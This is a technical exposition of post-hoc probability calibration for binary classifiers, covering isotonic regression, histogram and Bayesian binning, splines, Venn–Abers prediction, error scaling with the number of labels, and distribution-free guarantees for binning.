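Take eight calibration cases, in order of score, with the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The values of the blocks change as follows:

1. At the start there are eight blocks: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
2. Case 2 has a higher value than case 3. Merging them gives a block with a value of 1/2.
3. That block is still higher than case 4, so the algorithm merges again. Cases 2 to 4 now have a value of 1/3.
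4. Case 6 is higher than case 7. Merging them gives 1/2.
5. Case 5, with a value of 1, is higher than this new block. Merging again gives cases 5 to 7 a value of 2/3.
6. The values are now 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are in order, so the algorithm stops.

The table compares the result with histogram binning on the same cases, using four bins of two.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
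| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Four equal-mass bins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The histogram assigns the two highest-scoring cases a lower probability of being positive than the two below them. Isotonic regression, fitted to the same eight labels, treats such reversals as noise and removes them by averaging.

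The method merges two neighbouring blocks that are out of order because the best non-decreasing function gives them a common value, and the common value with the smallest squared error is the mean of their labels. When several cases have the same score, the method first averages their labels and weights that average by the number of cases.

The solution can also be read from a plot of the running count of positives against the running count of cases, taken from the lowest score to the highest. For the eight cases, the count of positives goes 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. A string pulled taut beneath the points, from the origin to the last point, bends at cases 1, 4 and 7. The slopes of its four straight pieces, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, are the fitted probabilities. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) shows that the method is equivalent to taking the convex hull of the ROC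 curve, which fills in the curve's dents with straight lines. Each line corresponds to a block.

Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that the solution that minimizes squared error is also optimal for every other regular proper scoring rule, including log loss. Fitting with log loss therefore gives the same map and does not prevent predictions of 0 and 1, because predicting 0 for a block of negatives adds no log loss on the calibration cases.

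Isotonic regression is thus a kind of histogram binning in which the labels determine the bin boundaries. Blocks tend to be narrow where the true curve is steep and wide where it is flat. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) derives the maximum number of blocks with different values. The value of a block of m cases must be a fraction with denominator m, so small blocks can take only a few different values. With n binary labels, the maximum is about 0.88 × n^(2/3). The exact formula gives 4 for eight labels, which the example attains, and 20 for 100 labels. Real data usually produce far fewer blocks, because the maximum requires a very particular arrangement of labels. When the scores carry no information, the expected number grows only logarithmically with n.

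Isotonic regression assumes that higher scores mean higher probabilities. In one 2014 simulation, Naeini and colleagues trained a linear SVM on two classes that no straight line could separate. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Platt scaling left the AUC at 0.50, isotonic regression raised it to 0.65, and histogram binning raised it to 0.84. The scores contained information about the classes, but the probability rose with the score in some places and fell in others, and of the three methods only histogram binning could fit that pattern. In practice, a classifier that ranks this badly needs replacing more than recalibrating, so the assumption usually does little harm.

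### The blocks at the two ends

In the worked example, the first and last blocks contain one case each and have values of 0 and 1. Such extreme values are typical. If the lowest-scoring calibration case is negative, its block has a value of 0 because there are no lower-scoring cases to raise it, and the block includes every case before the first positive one.

Suppose 10% of low-scoring cases are positive. The lowest-scoring calibration case is then negative with probability 0.9, and whenever it is, isotonic regression predicts 0 for the lowest scores. A histogram bin of ten such cases has a 35% chance of predicting 0. Isotonic regression therefore produces a false zero much more often, although usually for fewer cases. On average, nine negatives come before the first positive, which is nearly a tenth of a calibration set of 100. About one in ten new cases that fall in this range will be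 positive, even though their predicted probability is 0.

New cases with scores outside the range of the calibration scores make the problem worse. The method doesn't define a value for them, and *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* follows the common practice of giving them the value at the nearest end of the range. In the example, any new score above 0.95 gets a probability of 1 based on one positive case.

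If the calibration set has N+ positives and a new positive case arrives from the same population, each of the N+ + 1 positives is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new case is therefore lowest with probability 1/(N+ + 1), and when it is, the isotonic map will nearly always give it a probability of 0 if positives are rare at the bottom of the range. With 5 positives in the calibration set, about one future positive in 6 gets a probability of 0, compared with one in 26 for 25 positives and one in 251 for 250. More labels make this error rarer but never eliminate it, so a large enough test set will almost certainly contain one.

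Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, trained six kinds of classifier on 4,000 records from a census dataset, recalibrated them on another 1,000 and tested them on the remaining 43,842. After isotonic regression, the log loss was infinite for all six, yet the Brier score was better than with Platt scaling for most of them. A few predictions that give the true class a probability of 0 can make the log loss infinite while hardly changing the Brier score. Whether such predictions matter in practice depends on how someone uses a probability of exactly 0.

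The simplest remedy is to clip the output, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99. This keeps the log loss finite, but the limits are arbitrary. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) discusses the same overfitting at the two ends and suggests merging an end block with its neighbour. In the example, merging both end blocks would reduce the four values to two, 1/4 for the lower four cases and 3/4 for the upper four.

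A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues proposed adding two invented cases before fitting, a positive one scoring below all the real ones and a negative one scoring above them. The correction is strong with only eight real cases, because the blocks become 2 positives in 5 and 3 in 5, and the map gives 0.4 to the lower half and 0.6 to the upper half. With 5,000 cases, the two additions would change little except at the ends.

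### Averaging over different binnings

The output of histogram binning can change considerably with the number of bins, B. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht avoided having to choose a single B in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). Their method, Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ), fits many equal-mass histograms with different numbers of bins and averages their outputs, weighting each histogram by its posterior probability. This weight is higher for a histogram that makes the observed labels more probable after averaging over all possible rates in its bins.

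A simplified version with the eight cases shows how the weighting works. Suppose the only candidates are one bin of eight and two bins of four, both equally plausible in advance, and that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible in each bin. The observed labels then have probability 1/630 with one bin and 1/400 with two, so the two-bin histogram gets a weight of 0.61. It estimates 0.25 for the lower four cases, which have one positive among them, while the single bin estimates 0.5 for all eight. The weighted average for the lower four is 0.35.

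Averaging moves the estimates toward the overall rate when the labels don't clearly favour the finer histogram. It also replaces a few large jumps with more, smaller ones, because the histograms have different bin edges. The result is still a step function, so some different scores still get the same estimate.

### Replacing the steps with slopes

Isotonic regression never reverses the base model's ranking of two cases, but it ties all cases in the same block. Centred isotonic regression removes most of these ties by placing each block's value at the average score of its cases and drawing straight lines between these points.

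In the example, the second block has an average score of 0.27 and a value of 0.33, and the third has an average score of 0.68 and a value of 0.67. A score of 0.40 is about a third of the way between the two averages, so its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.44. A score of 0.15 is below the second block's average, and its probability drops from 0.33 to 0.15. The three cases in the second block now have different probabilities, in the order of their scores. The straight lines don't fix the ends, where the values are still 0 and 1.

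Joining the points assumes only that the probability changes gradually between blocks, which is a mild guess about the shape of the true curve. This seems to help. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that the centred version clearly outperformed standard isotonic regression, and they attribute the difference to smoothness.

A smoothing spline assumes gradual change from the start. A spline is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join without kinks. The calibration method fits a curve S that makes the following sum as small as possible:

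loss on the calibration labels + λ ∫ S″(x)² dx.

The second derivative S″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so the second term penalizes wiggles. If λ is very large, the curve becomes a straight line. If it is close to zero, the curve bends to follow individual labels. The penalty therefore controls how flexible the curve is, as the number of bins does for a histogram, but without merging scores or creating jumps. Among the binary methods in *CalArena*, spline calibration ranked fourth on average, behind three logistic curves and ahead of every other nonparametric map.

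A related method fits the spline to the running share of positives, the same kind of plot used to construct an isotonic fit. The running share is much less noisy than the individual labels, so a smooth curve fits it easily, and the curve's slope at any point is the estimated probability. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes a hybrid from 2011 that draws a smooth rising spline through selected points of an isotonic fit.

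### Venn–Abers prediction

All the maps so far give a single number, whether it comes from three labels or three thousand. Venn–Abers prediction gives two, and the distance between them is a warning. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced the method, and took the second half of its name from the initials of the five statisticians who published the 1955 algorithm. Vovk and colleagues later adapted it to a separate calibration set, as follows:

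1. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression, and call the new case's value p₀.
2. Change its label to 1, fit again, and call the new value p₁.
3. Report both numbers. The second is always larger.

In the example, a new case with a score of 0.98 gets p₁ = 1 if it is labelled 1. If it is labelled 0, it becomes a negative case with the highest score, and the algorithm has to merge it with the four cases below. The merged block has 3 positives among 5 cases, so p₀ = 0.6. Ordinary isotonic regression would have reported 1, with no indication that a single label could lower the estimate to 0.6.

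Of the two numbers, the one for the new case's true label is perfectly calibrated. If the nine cases are independent draws from the same population, and we know all their true labels but not which case is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. Each block's value is the share of positives in that block, so among the occasions when the new case falls in a block with value p, the event happens in a fraction p.

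Nobody knows which of the two numbers is right until the outcome is known. Vovk and Petej also point out that this kind of guarantee is easy to satisfy. With k positives among n calibration cases, a forecaster could ignore the scores and always report k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). That pair has the same property, just as a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Venn–Abers prediction is useful because it combines the guarantee with the base model's ranking.

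When a decision requires a single probability, Vovk and colleagues combine the pair into

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

With this choice, the extra log loss compared with using the correct member of the pair is the same for either outcome. For the score of 0.98 it gives 1/1.4 = 0.71. The combined value lies between 1/(N− + 2) and 1 − 1/(N+ + 2), so it can't reach 0 or 1. These limits equal the smoothed targets in Platt scaling, although the two methods derive them differently.

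The next table gives the output of each method for four new cases, all from the same eight labels.

| Method | Score 0.02 | Score 0.30 | Score 0.60 | Score 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, four bins | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Venn–Abers pair | 0 and 0.40 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.60 and 1 |
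| Venn–Abers combined | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the gap between the two numbers as a measure of uncertainty that widens when isotonic regression overfits a small sample. The gap does tend to widen then, but it isn't a confidence interval. If a new case falls inside a block of m cases and its label doesn't rearrange the blocks, the two numbers differ by 1/(m + 1). For a block of 100 cases, the gap is about 0.01, while the standard error of the block's average at a true rate of 0.5 is 0.05, about five times as large. A wide gap is therefore a good reason for distrust, but a narrow one shows only that one more label would not have changed the answer much.

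In the census experiment with 1,000 calibration cases, the combined Venn–Abers probabilities had a finite log loss for all six classifiers, while isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six. The improvement in Brier score was much smaller. For logistic regression, the score fell from 0.1104 to 0.1094 (on the usual scale, which is a quarter of the paper's). More recent results are mixed. Berta and colleagues found that Venn–Abers prediction barely improved on the uncorrected scores of models for tabular data, though it ranked fourth in their 13 experiments with binary image classifiers. The method reliably removes isotonic regression's false certainty at the two ends, but has the same steps everywhere else.

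## Why the better method depends on the number of labels

Platt scaling varies less from one held-out set to another when labels are few, but histogram binning can correct more kinds of miscalibration when there are enough labels. Formulas for the two methods' errors show roughly how many labels histogram binning needs to become the better choice, and when it is better not to recalibrate.

### Variance and bias

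For a case with score s, using a fitted map g instead of the ideal map g\* raises the expected Brier score by (g(s) − g\*(s))². The average of this increase over new cases is the fitted map's excess Brier score.

The fitted map depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set. Let ḡ(s) be its average value at s over all possible calibration sets of size n. The expected excess at s is then

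E[(g(s) − g\*(s))²] = E[(g(s) − ḡ(s))²] + (ḡ(s) − g\*(s))².

The cross term drops out because g(s) − ḡ(s) averages to zero. The variance, E[(g(s) − ḡ(s))²], measures how much the map changes from one calibration set to another. The squared bias, (ḡ(s) − g\*(s))², is the error that would remain after averaging the maps from many calibration sets.

### The error of a fitted curve

Take a logistic map with k parameters, such as temperature scaling (k = 1) or Platt scaling on logits (k = 2). Let x be the list of k inputs that the parameters multiply, which for Platt scaling are the logit and the constant 1. If the family contains the true curve, the variance follows in four steps:

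1. The Fisher information from n cases is the matrix I = n E[p(1 − p)xxᵀ].
2. The fitted log odds at x have a variance of about xᵀI⁻¹x.
3. A small change in the log odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of the probability is therefore [p(1 − p)]² xᵀI⁻¹x.
4. One factor of p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The rest, p(1 − p)xᵀI⁻¹x, averages exactly k/n over cases.

The variance is therefore at most about k/(4n). For Platt scaling that is 1/(2n), or 0.005 with 100 labels and 0.0005 with 1,000. The true value is often lower. For example, it is 0.32/n if the scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

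Let b be Platt scaling's bias from misspecification, measured as the root-mean-square distance between the true curve and the curve it would fit with unlimited labels. With n labels, its excess Brier score is at most about 1/(2n) + b².

### The cube-root rule for bins

For equal-mass binning, suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true curve is close to the diagonal, so the true rate is roughly the score. Each of the B bins holds n/B cases, so the estimated rate in a bin with true rate θ has variance θ(1 − θ)B/n. Over evenly spread rates, θ(1 − θ) averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the average variance is B/(6n).

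The bias comes from giving one probability to cases whose true rates differ. The rates within a bin cover an interval of width 1/B, and values spread evenly over an interval of width w have variance w²/12. The loss within bins is therefore 1/(12B²), and the total is

B/(6n) + 1/(12B²).

The derivative of the error with respect to B is 1/(6n) − 1/(6B³), which is zero at B = n^(1/3). The error at that point is 0.25 n^(−2/3). Halving this error takes 2.8 times as many labels, whereas halving the variance of a fitted curve takes twice as many.

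The exact number of bins matters little. With 1,000 labels, 10 bins is best, with an error of 0.0025, but 7 or 15 bins gives only 0.0029. Even 5 bins (0.0042) or 20 bins (0.0035) would be tolerable.

### Where binning overtakes Platt scaling

The table compares the two formulas, using the upper limit of 1/(2n) for the variance of Platt scaling.

| Labels | Best number of bins | Binning | Platt, b = 0 | Platt, b = 0.02 | Platt, b = 0.05 |
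|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 0.0044 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0030 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| 64,000 | 40 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |

Binning overtakes the S-curve at roughly 700 labels if the S-curve misses the true curve by 0.05, and at roughly 13,700 if it misses by 0.02. Using the exact variance of 0.32/n instead of the upper limit moves these points to about 800 and 14,400 labels. If the S-curve has the right shape, binning never catches up.

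The two methods cross at roughly 1/(8b³) labels. This figure is somewhat too high because the formula ignores the variance of the fitted curve. Because b is cubed, halving the misspecification multiplies the required number of labels by about eight. Users rarely know b, so crossing points observed in experiments are a better guide than a guess at its value.

According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), a fitted curve needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to reach a calibration error of ε, while binning with B bins needs on the order of B/ε². The figure for fitted curves assumes that at least one curve in the family has a calibration error that low.

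Isotonic regression does somewhat better than the best histogram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows that the error of isotonic regression also falls like n^(−2/3). If the scores take only a few distinct values, the error falls faster, like 1/n, because each value eventually gets its own average. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, isotonic regression had a smaller error at every sample size than binning with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or with n^(1/6), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2) equal-mass bins.

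When scores are evenly spread and the true curve is diagonal, large-sample theory puts the error of isotonic regression at about 0.195 n^(−2/3), a fifth lower than that of the best histogram. Isotonic regression would then become more accurate than Platt scaling at about 350 labels for b = 0.05 and 8,800 for b = 0.02. The figure of 350 is probably too low, because the theory ignores the overconfident blocks at the two ends.

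### What has been proved about the rule

The cube-root rule is older than its proof for recalibration. In 2014 Naeini and colleagues recommended about n^(1/3) bins, borrowing the figure from the theory of histogram classifiers. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, proved the same scaling for equal-mass binning without requiring evenly spread scores or a diagonal curve. Their proof needs independent calibration cases and three conditions:

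- The scores have a continuous distribution, so there are no ties.
- The true rate never falls as the score rises.
- Between any two scores, the true rate rises by at most K times the share of cases that lie between them, for some constant K.

With high probability, the error from noise is then at most of order B/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and the refinement loss is at most 8K²/B². Balancing the two gives about n^(1/3) bins and an error of order n^(−2/3). If the last condition fails, the proven bound on the refinement loss weakens to 2/B, and balancing it against the noise gives about √n bins and a larger error, of order 1/√n.

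The theorem shows how the error scales, but its constants are too loose for planning. For 1,000 labels, 10 bins and K = 1, it guarantees with 90% confidence that the error is below 0.114, but the expected error in the example above is 0.0025.

Sun and colleagues also ran simulations with between 100 and 10 million labels. The positive and negative cases followed separate bell curves, and the base model was underconfident. The noise error scaled as B^0.93/n^0.97, close to the predicted B/n, and the refinement loss fell as B^(−1.75), a little more slowly than predicted. The best number of bins scaled as n^(1/3), and using slightly more or fewer bins changed the error little.

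Gupta and Ramdas suggest using fewer bins than the cube root of the number of labels: 5 instead of 10 for 1,000 labels, 10 instead of 17 for 5,000, and 22 instead of 27 for 20,000. They want every bin to be accurate at once, whatever the data distribution, which is a stricter aim than a low average error. With about 150 labels, they consider a single bin reasonable if nothing is known about the data. That would be a poor choice in the evenly spread example, where one bin has an excess Brier score of 0.085 and five bins have 0.009.

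Later theory has extended the rule without improving on it. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that about n^(1/3) bins is also best for estimating a model's calibration error, with either equal-mass or equal-width bins. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) finds that assuming a smoother true curve doesn't improve the rate. The limit comes from binning itself, which gives every score in a bin the same value and so can't follow the curve's slope within the bin, however smooth the curve is.

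*On Binscatter* (2019), an econometrics paper about averaging data within equal-mass bins, shows that the error falls faster with a more flexible fit in each bin. With a straight line in each bin instead of a constant, the best number of bins grows like n^(1/5) and the error falls like n^(−4/5). With cubic curves, the error falls like n^(−8/9), close to the 1/n of a parametric map. These rates require the true curve to be smooth enough. They are one possible explanation for why spline calibration did better than every binning method in *CalArena*.

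### When the assumptions fail

*On Binscatter* also gives the error of ordinary binning for other score distributions. The formula is simplest in terms of each case's rank, u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let V be the average of θ(1 − θ) over cases, and D the average squared slope of the true rate plotted against u. Then

error ≈ VB/n + D/(12B²), and the best B is (Dn/(6V))^(1/3).

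Evenly spread scores on the diagonal have V = 1/6 and D = 1, and these values give the simple rule. The next table adds two populations in which only 5% of cases are positive.

| True rate at rank u | V | D | Best number of bins, n = 1,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 to 100% | 0.167 | 1 | 10 | 0.0025 |
| Rises evenly from 0 to 10% | 0.047 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| u¹⁹: near 0 for most cases, near 100% for the very highest | 0.024 | 9.8 | 41 | 0.0015 |

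The two rare-event populations have the same number of positives but need very different numbers of bins. In one, the rate rises only to 10%, so there is little detail to preserve and averaging away the noise matters more. In the other, nearly all the risk is in the top few percent of scores, so the bins must be narrow there. Equal-mass bins can't be narrow only at the top, so most of the 41 bins cover cases with rates close to zero.

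The formula assumes that the density of scores never approaches zero within their range. If high scores become extremely sparse, D can be infinite, and the cube-root rule may not hold. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) describes software that estimates the two constants from the data and uses them to choose the number of bins, but with few labels those estimates are noisy too.

Small errors in the table can also be misleading when events are rare. With 100 labels and a 5% event rate, the variance of Platt scaling is roughly 2 × 0.0475/100, or 0.001. That corresponds to a typical error of 3 percentage points in probabilities that average 5%.

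The variance formula for fitted curves is a large-sample approximation that fails when the scores separate the two classes. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, show that the probability of separation depends on signal strength as well as the number of inputs. Platt's smoothed targets prevent this failure, but they add a bias that the formula leaves out.

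Both formulas also assume that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same population. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested recalibration on models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. Depending on the random seed, fitting on recent data made later predictions worse in 14 to 17 of 48 trials. The paper attributes this to drift rather than a shortage of labels, so collecting more labels from the earlier period wouldn't have helped. A simple rule predicts harm whenever subtracting the model's average error in the calibration data would increase its average error on the later day. In one set of 48 trials, the rule correctly identified whether recalibration did harm in 42.

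### When to leave the scores alone

Without a calibration map, a base model has no variance from fitting one, so its excess Brier score is just its squared calibration error, c², where c is the root-mean-square gap between the scores and the true rates. Recalibration helps only if the map's variance and squared bias add up to less than c².

For Platt scaling this requires n to be above about 1/(2(c² − b²)). If b is as large as c, no number of labels is enough. For binning with evenly spread scores, n has to exceed 1/(8c³).

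| Miscalibration of base model, c | Excess Brier score, c² | Labels for Platt scaling to break even (b = 0) | Labels for binning to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 1,250 | 15,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 125,000 |

The figures for Platt scaling are somewhat cautious because they use the upper limit on its variance. With the exact variance for evenly spread scores, they fall by about a third. Misspecification raises them, so if c is 0.05 and b is 0.04, the figure of 200 labels rises to about 560.

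If c is 0.02 and there are 100 labels, leaving the scores alone gives an error of 0.0004. Under the same assumptions, the variance is about 0.0012 for temperature scaling and 0.0032 for Platt scaling, and the best histogram has an error of about 0.012. All three methods make the model worse on average, even though it was already slightly miscalibrated.

In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) measured this harm in a pre-registered simulation where every patient's true risk was known. One of the models was TabPFN-3.5, a neural network that is pretrained on simulated tables and reads the user's training data as a prompt. With 500 training patients and an event rate of 10%, its average absolute calibration error was 0.015. Platt scaling on the logits, fitted to 100 further patients, raised the error to 0.035.

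The variance formula predicts errors of about this size. With p(1 − p) near 0.09, two parameters and 100 labels give a variance of 0.0018, or a root-mean-square error of 0.042, and the average absolute error should be somewhat smaller. With 500 labels the root-mean-square error would be 0.019, which is still too large for a very good model such as TabPFN-3.5, whose error was only about 0.007 after training on 3,000 patients. For models trained on that many patients, fitting the curve to 500 more raised the error by 0.004 to 0.011, except for one model whose default setting made it overconfident, where the error rose by at most 0.005. Isotonic regression did worse than the fitted curves with both 100 and 500 labels.

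Recalibration did help where the base model was poor. A logistic regression trained on 200 patients, only about six of whom had the event, had an error of 0.019. Recalibrating it with 500 labels cut the error to 0.008. The gains were larger on real stroke data in which the event rate was 80% in one population and 55% in the other. Recalibrating on 500 local patients reduced the estimated error from at least 0.20 to between 0.014 and 0.023.

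Recent results in *CalArena* fit the same pattern. Berta and colleagues ranked the uncorrected scores alongside the calibration methods. On 832 experiments with classical models for tabular data, the uncorrected scores beat about half of the competing methods on average, and the best map beat only about 60%. Binning made these models worse. On the 13 experiments with image classifiers, the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods, and the best map beat more than 80%. Recalibration probably helped the image models more because they were much more miscalibrated to begin with.

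*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports that recalibration helped on five datasets where the initial ECE was above 0.01, but increased the estimated ECE on two datasets, with 1,319 and 1,000 cases, where the models were already well calibrated. Estimates from datasets this small are noisy, so the two increases are weaker evidence than Ebrahim's simulation.

Sparse data in one part of the range can have the same effect. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) studies forecasts of how far a quantity will exceed a threshold, where only the calibration cases above the threshold are informative. When there were few of these cases, leaving the forecasts unchanged worked best. As their number grew, applying more of the fitted correction became worthwhile. The simulations did not identify a number of cases above which recalibration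 would be safe in general.

Recalibration can do harm even with a very large calibration set. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) considers a base model that is already correct. As the number of labels grows, the damage from isotonic regression vanishes, but the damage from simple binning may remain. With ten fixed bins and evenly spread scores, the loss within bins stays at 0.0008 however many labels there are, which is twice the excess Brier score of a base model whose scores are off by 0.02.

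## Guarantees for binning and the scaling-binning hybrid

The formulas that compare Platt scaling with binning assume evenly spread scores or a smooth true curve. A distribution-free guarantee needs neither assumption and limits the calibration error for any data distribution, provided that the calibration cases and the new cases are drawn independently from that distribution. Histogram binning has such a guarantee and Platt scaling cannot, but with few labels the limit is often too loose to help. Scaling-binning, a hybrid of the two methods, has the low variance of a fitted curve, but it also depends on the curve having the right shape.

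### Marginal and conditional calibration

A guarantee comes with a tolerance ε and a failure probability α. Write h(X) = g(f(X)) for the corrected probability. Gupta and Ramdas define marginal calibration as

P( |E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α,

where both the new case and the calibration set are random. Conditional calibration is stricter:

P( |E[Y | h(X) = r] − r| ≤ ε for every output r ) ≥ 1 − α.

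Only the calibration set is random in this second formula, and the tolerance has to hold at every output at once.

The earlier model outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the other 10%, and these outputs are wrong by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. A random new case has a 90% chance of receiving the output that is wrong by only 0.1, so the model is marginally calibrated with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. It is conditionally calibrated only if ε is at least 0.2, however few cases receive the output 0.8. If a hospital treats only patients with a score of 0.8, the score of every patient it treats is wrong by 0.2, even though the marginal guarantee still holds across all patients.

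Marginal calibration also combines the randomness of the calibration set with that of the new case. With α = 0.1, every calibration set might give a tenth of new cases a probability that is off by more than ε, or one set in ten might do so for all new cases and the other nine for none. A user has only one calibration set and can't tell which situation applies. Under conditional calibration, there is a 90% chance that the user's own set produces a map with every output within ε, and the ECE is then at most ε too.

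Even conditional calibration holds only on average across cases with the same output. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model states a confidence of 0.8 for four answers. The two answers on one topic have chances of 0.6 and 0.7 of being right, and the two on another topic have chances of 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.8, so the model is calibrated, but someone who asks only about the first topic gets right answers 65% of the time. Manggala and colleagues fit a separate histogram for each group of similar questions, which divides the labels among many more bins.

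A constant forecast is the easiest way to satisfy both definitions, and it needs only 150 labels to guarantee ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1 for any data distribution.

### Why Platt scaling cannot have a guarantee

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that no one-to-one calibration map can have a distribution-free guarantee with an ε that shrinks to zero as the labels accumulate. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration are all one-to-one, because they give different scores different probabilities. The proof has four steps:

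1. A one-to-one map only renames the scores, so the cases that share a corrected probability are the ones that shared a score. If the map is always within ε of the truth, the range from g(s) − ε to g(s) + ε is a valid confidence interval for the true rate at score s, for every distribution.
2. Take any population with continuous scores, draw a very long list of labelled cases from it, and treat the list as a population of its own. No two cases on the list have the same score. The true rate at each score is therefore the label of a single case, 0 or 1, and the interval has to contain that label with probability at least 1 − α.
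3. A small sample from a very long list is practically indistinguishable from a sample from the original population. The interval must therefore contain the label of a new case in the original population as well.
4. Suppose the true rate there is 0.5 at every score. An interval that usually contains an unpredictable label of 0 or 1 can't be narrow, and its average width is at least 0.5 − α.

The interval is 2ε wide, so with α = 0.1 the tolerance cannot fall below 0.2, even with a million labels. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of any parametric map with a continuous output. The argument doesn't apply to binning, which gives many scores the same output, so that many calibration cases provide evidence about each output. But discrete outputs alone are not enough. Rounding Platt's probabilities to two decimal places makes them discrete but doesn't correct a curve of the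 wrong shape.

The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution, in which the true rate jumps between 0 and 1 at almost equal scores. For example, every borrower with a score of 0.5001 might default while every borrower with a score of 0.5002 repays. Hardly anyone expects data like this, so the theorem implies little about how Platt scaling usually performs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that recent methods without distribution-free guarantees work well in practice, and fitted curves took the top three places among the binary methods in *CalArena*.

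A guarantee for Platt scaling requires assumptions about the data. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling of a linear classifier with many input features becomes calibrated as the held-out set grows.

Another option is a less demanding measure of error. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose the cutoff calibration error, which looks at ranges of probabilities instead of single values:

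largest value, over all intervals I, of | E[(Y − h(X)) · 1{h(X) in I}] |.

In the two-output example, the interval around 0.2 gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the interval around 0.8 gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and an interval containing both gives 0.07 because the errors have opposite signs. The cutoff error is the largest of these, 0.09, while the ECE is 0.11. If the cutoff error is small, acting whenever the probability exceeds a threshold is nearly as good as the best rule that acts only on higher scores.

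Rossellini and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound on the cutoff error of isotonic regression. For Platt scaling, they give a counterexample in which this error does not shrink to zero, however many labels there are. Platt scaling therefore has a second obstacle to a guarantee, besides its continuous outputs. Its curve can have the wrong shape, which can make it fail even the easier test of cutoff error.

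### The bound for histogram binning

Gupta and Ramdas proved in 2021 that histogram binning with equal-mass bins is conditionally calibrated. If n is at least 2B, then with probability at least 1 − α the error in every bin is at most

ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ),

where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The proof goes as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by score and use the scores at B − 1 fixed ranks as the bin edges. Leave the cases at the edges out of the averages. Every bin still has at least m = ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 cases.
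2. Given the edges, the cases inside a bin behave like fresh independent draws from the part of the population that scores between those edges. This is a known property of order statistics, the values of a sample in sorted order. The labels in the bin are therefore independent, and each is 1 with a probability equal to the bin's true rate.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent labels can stray. The chance that the average of m labels misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to α/B and solving for ε gives the formula.
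4. Each of the B bins fails with probability at most α/B, so the chance that any of them fails is at most α. This last step is a union bound.

If two bins have the same average, they share one output. The true rate at that output lies between the true rates of the two bins, so it is also within ε of the output.

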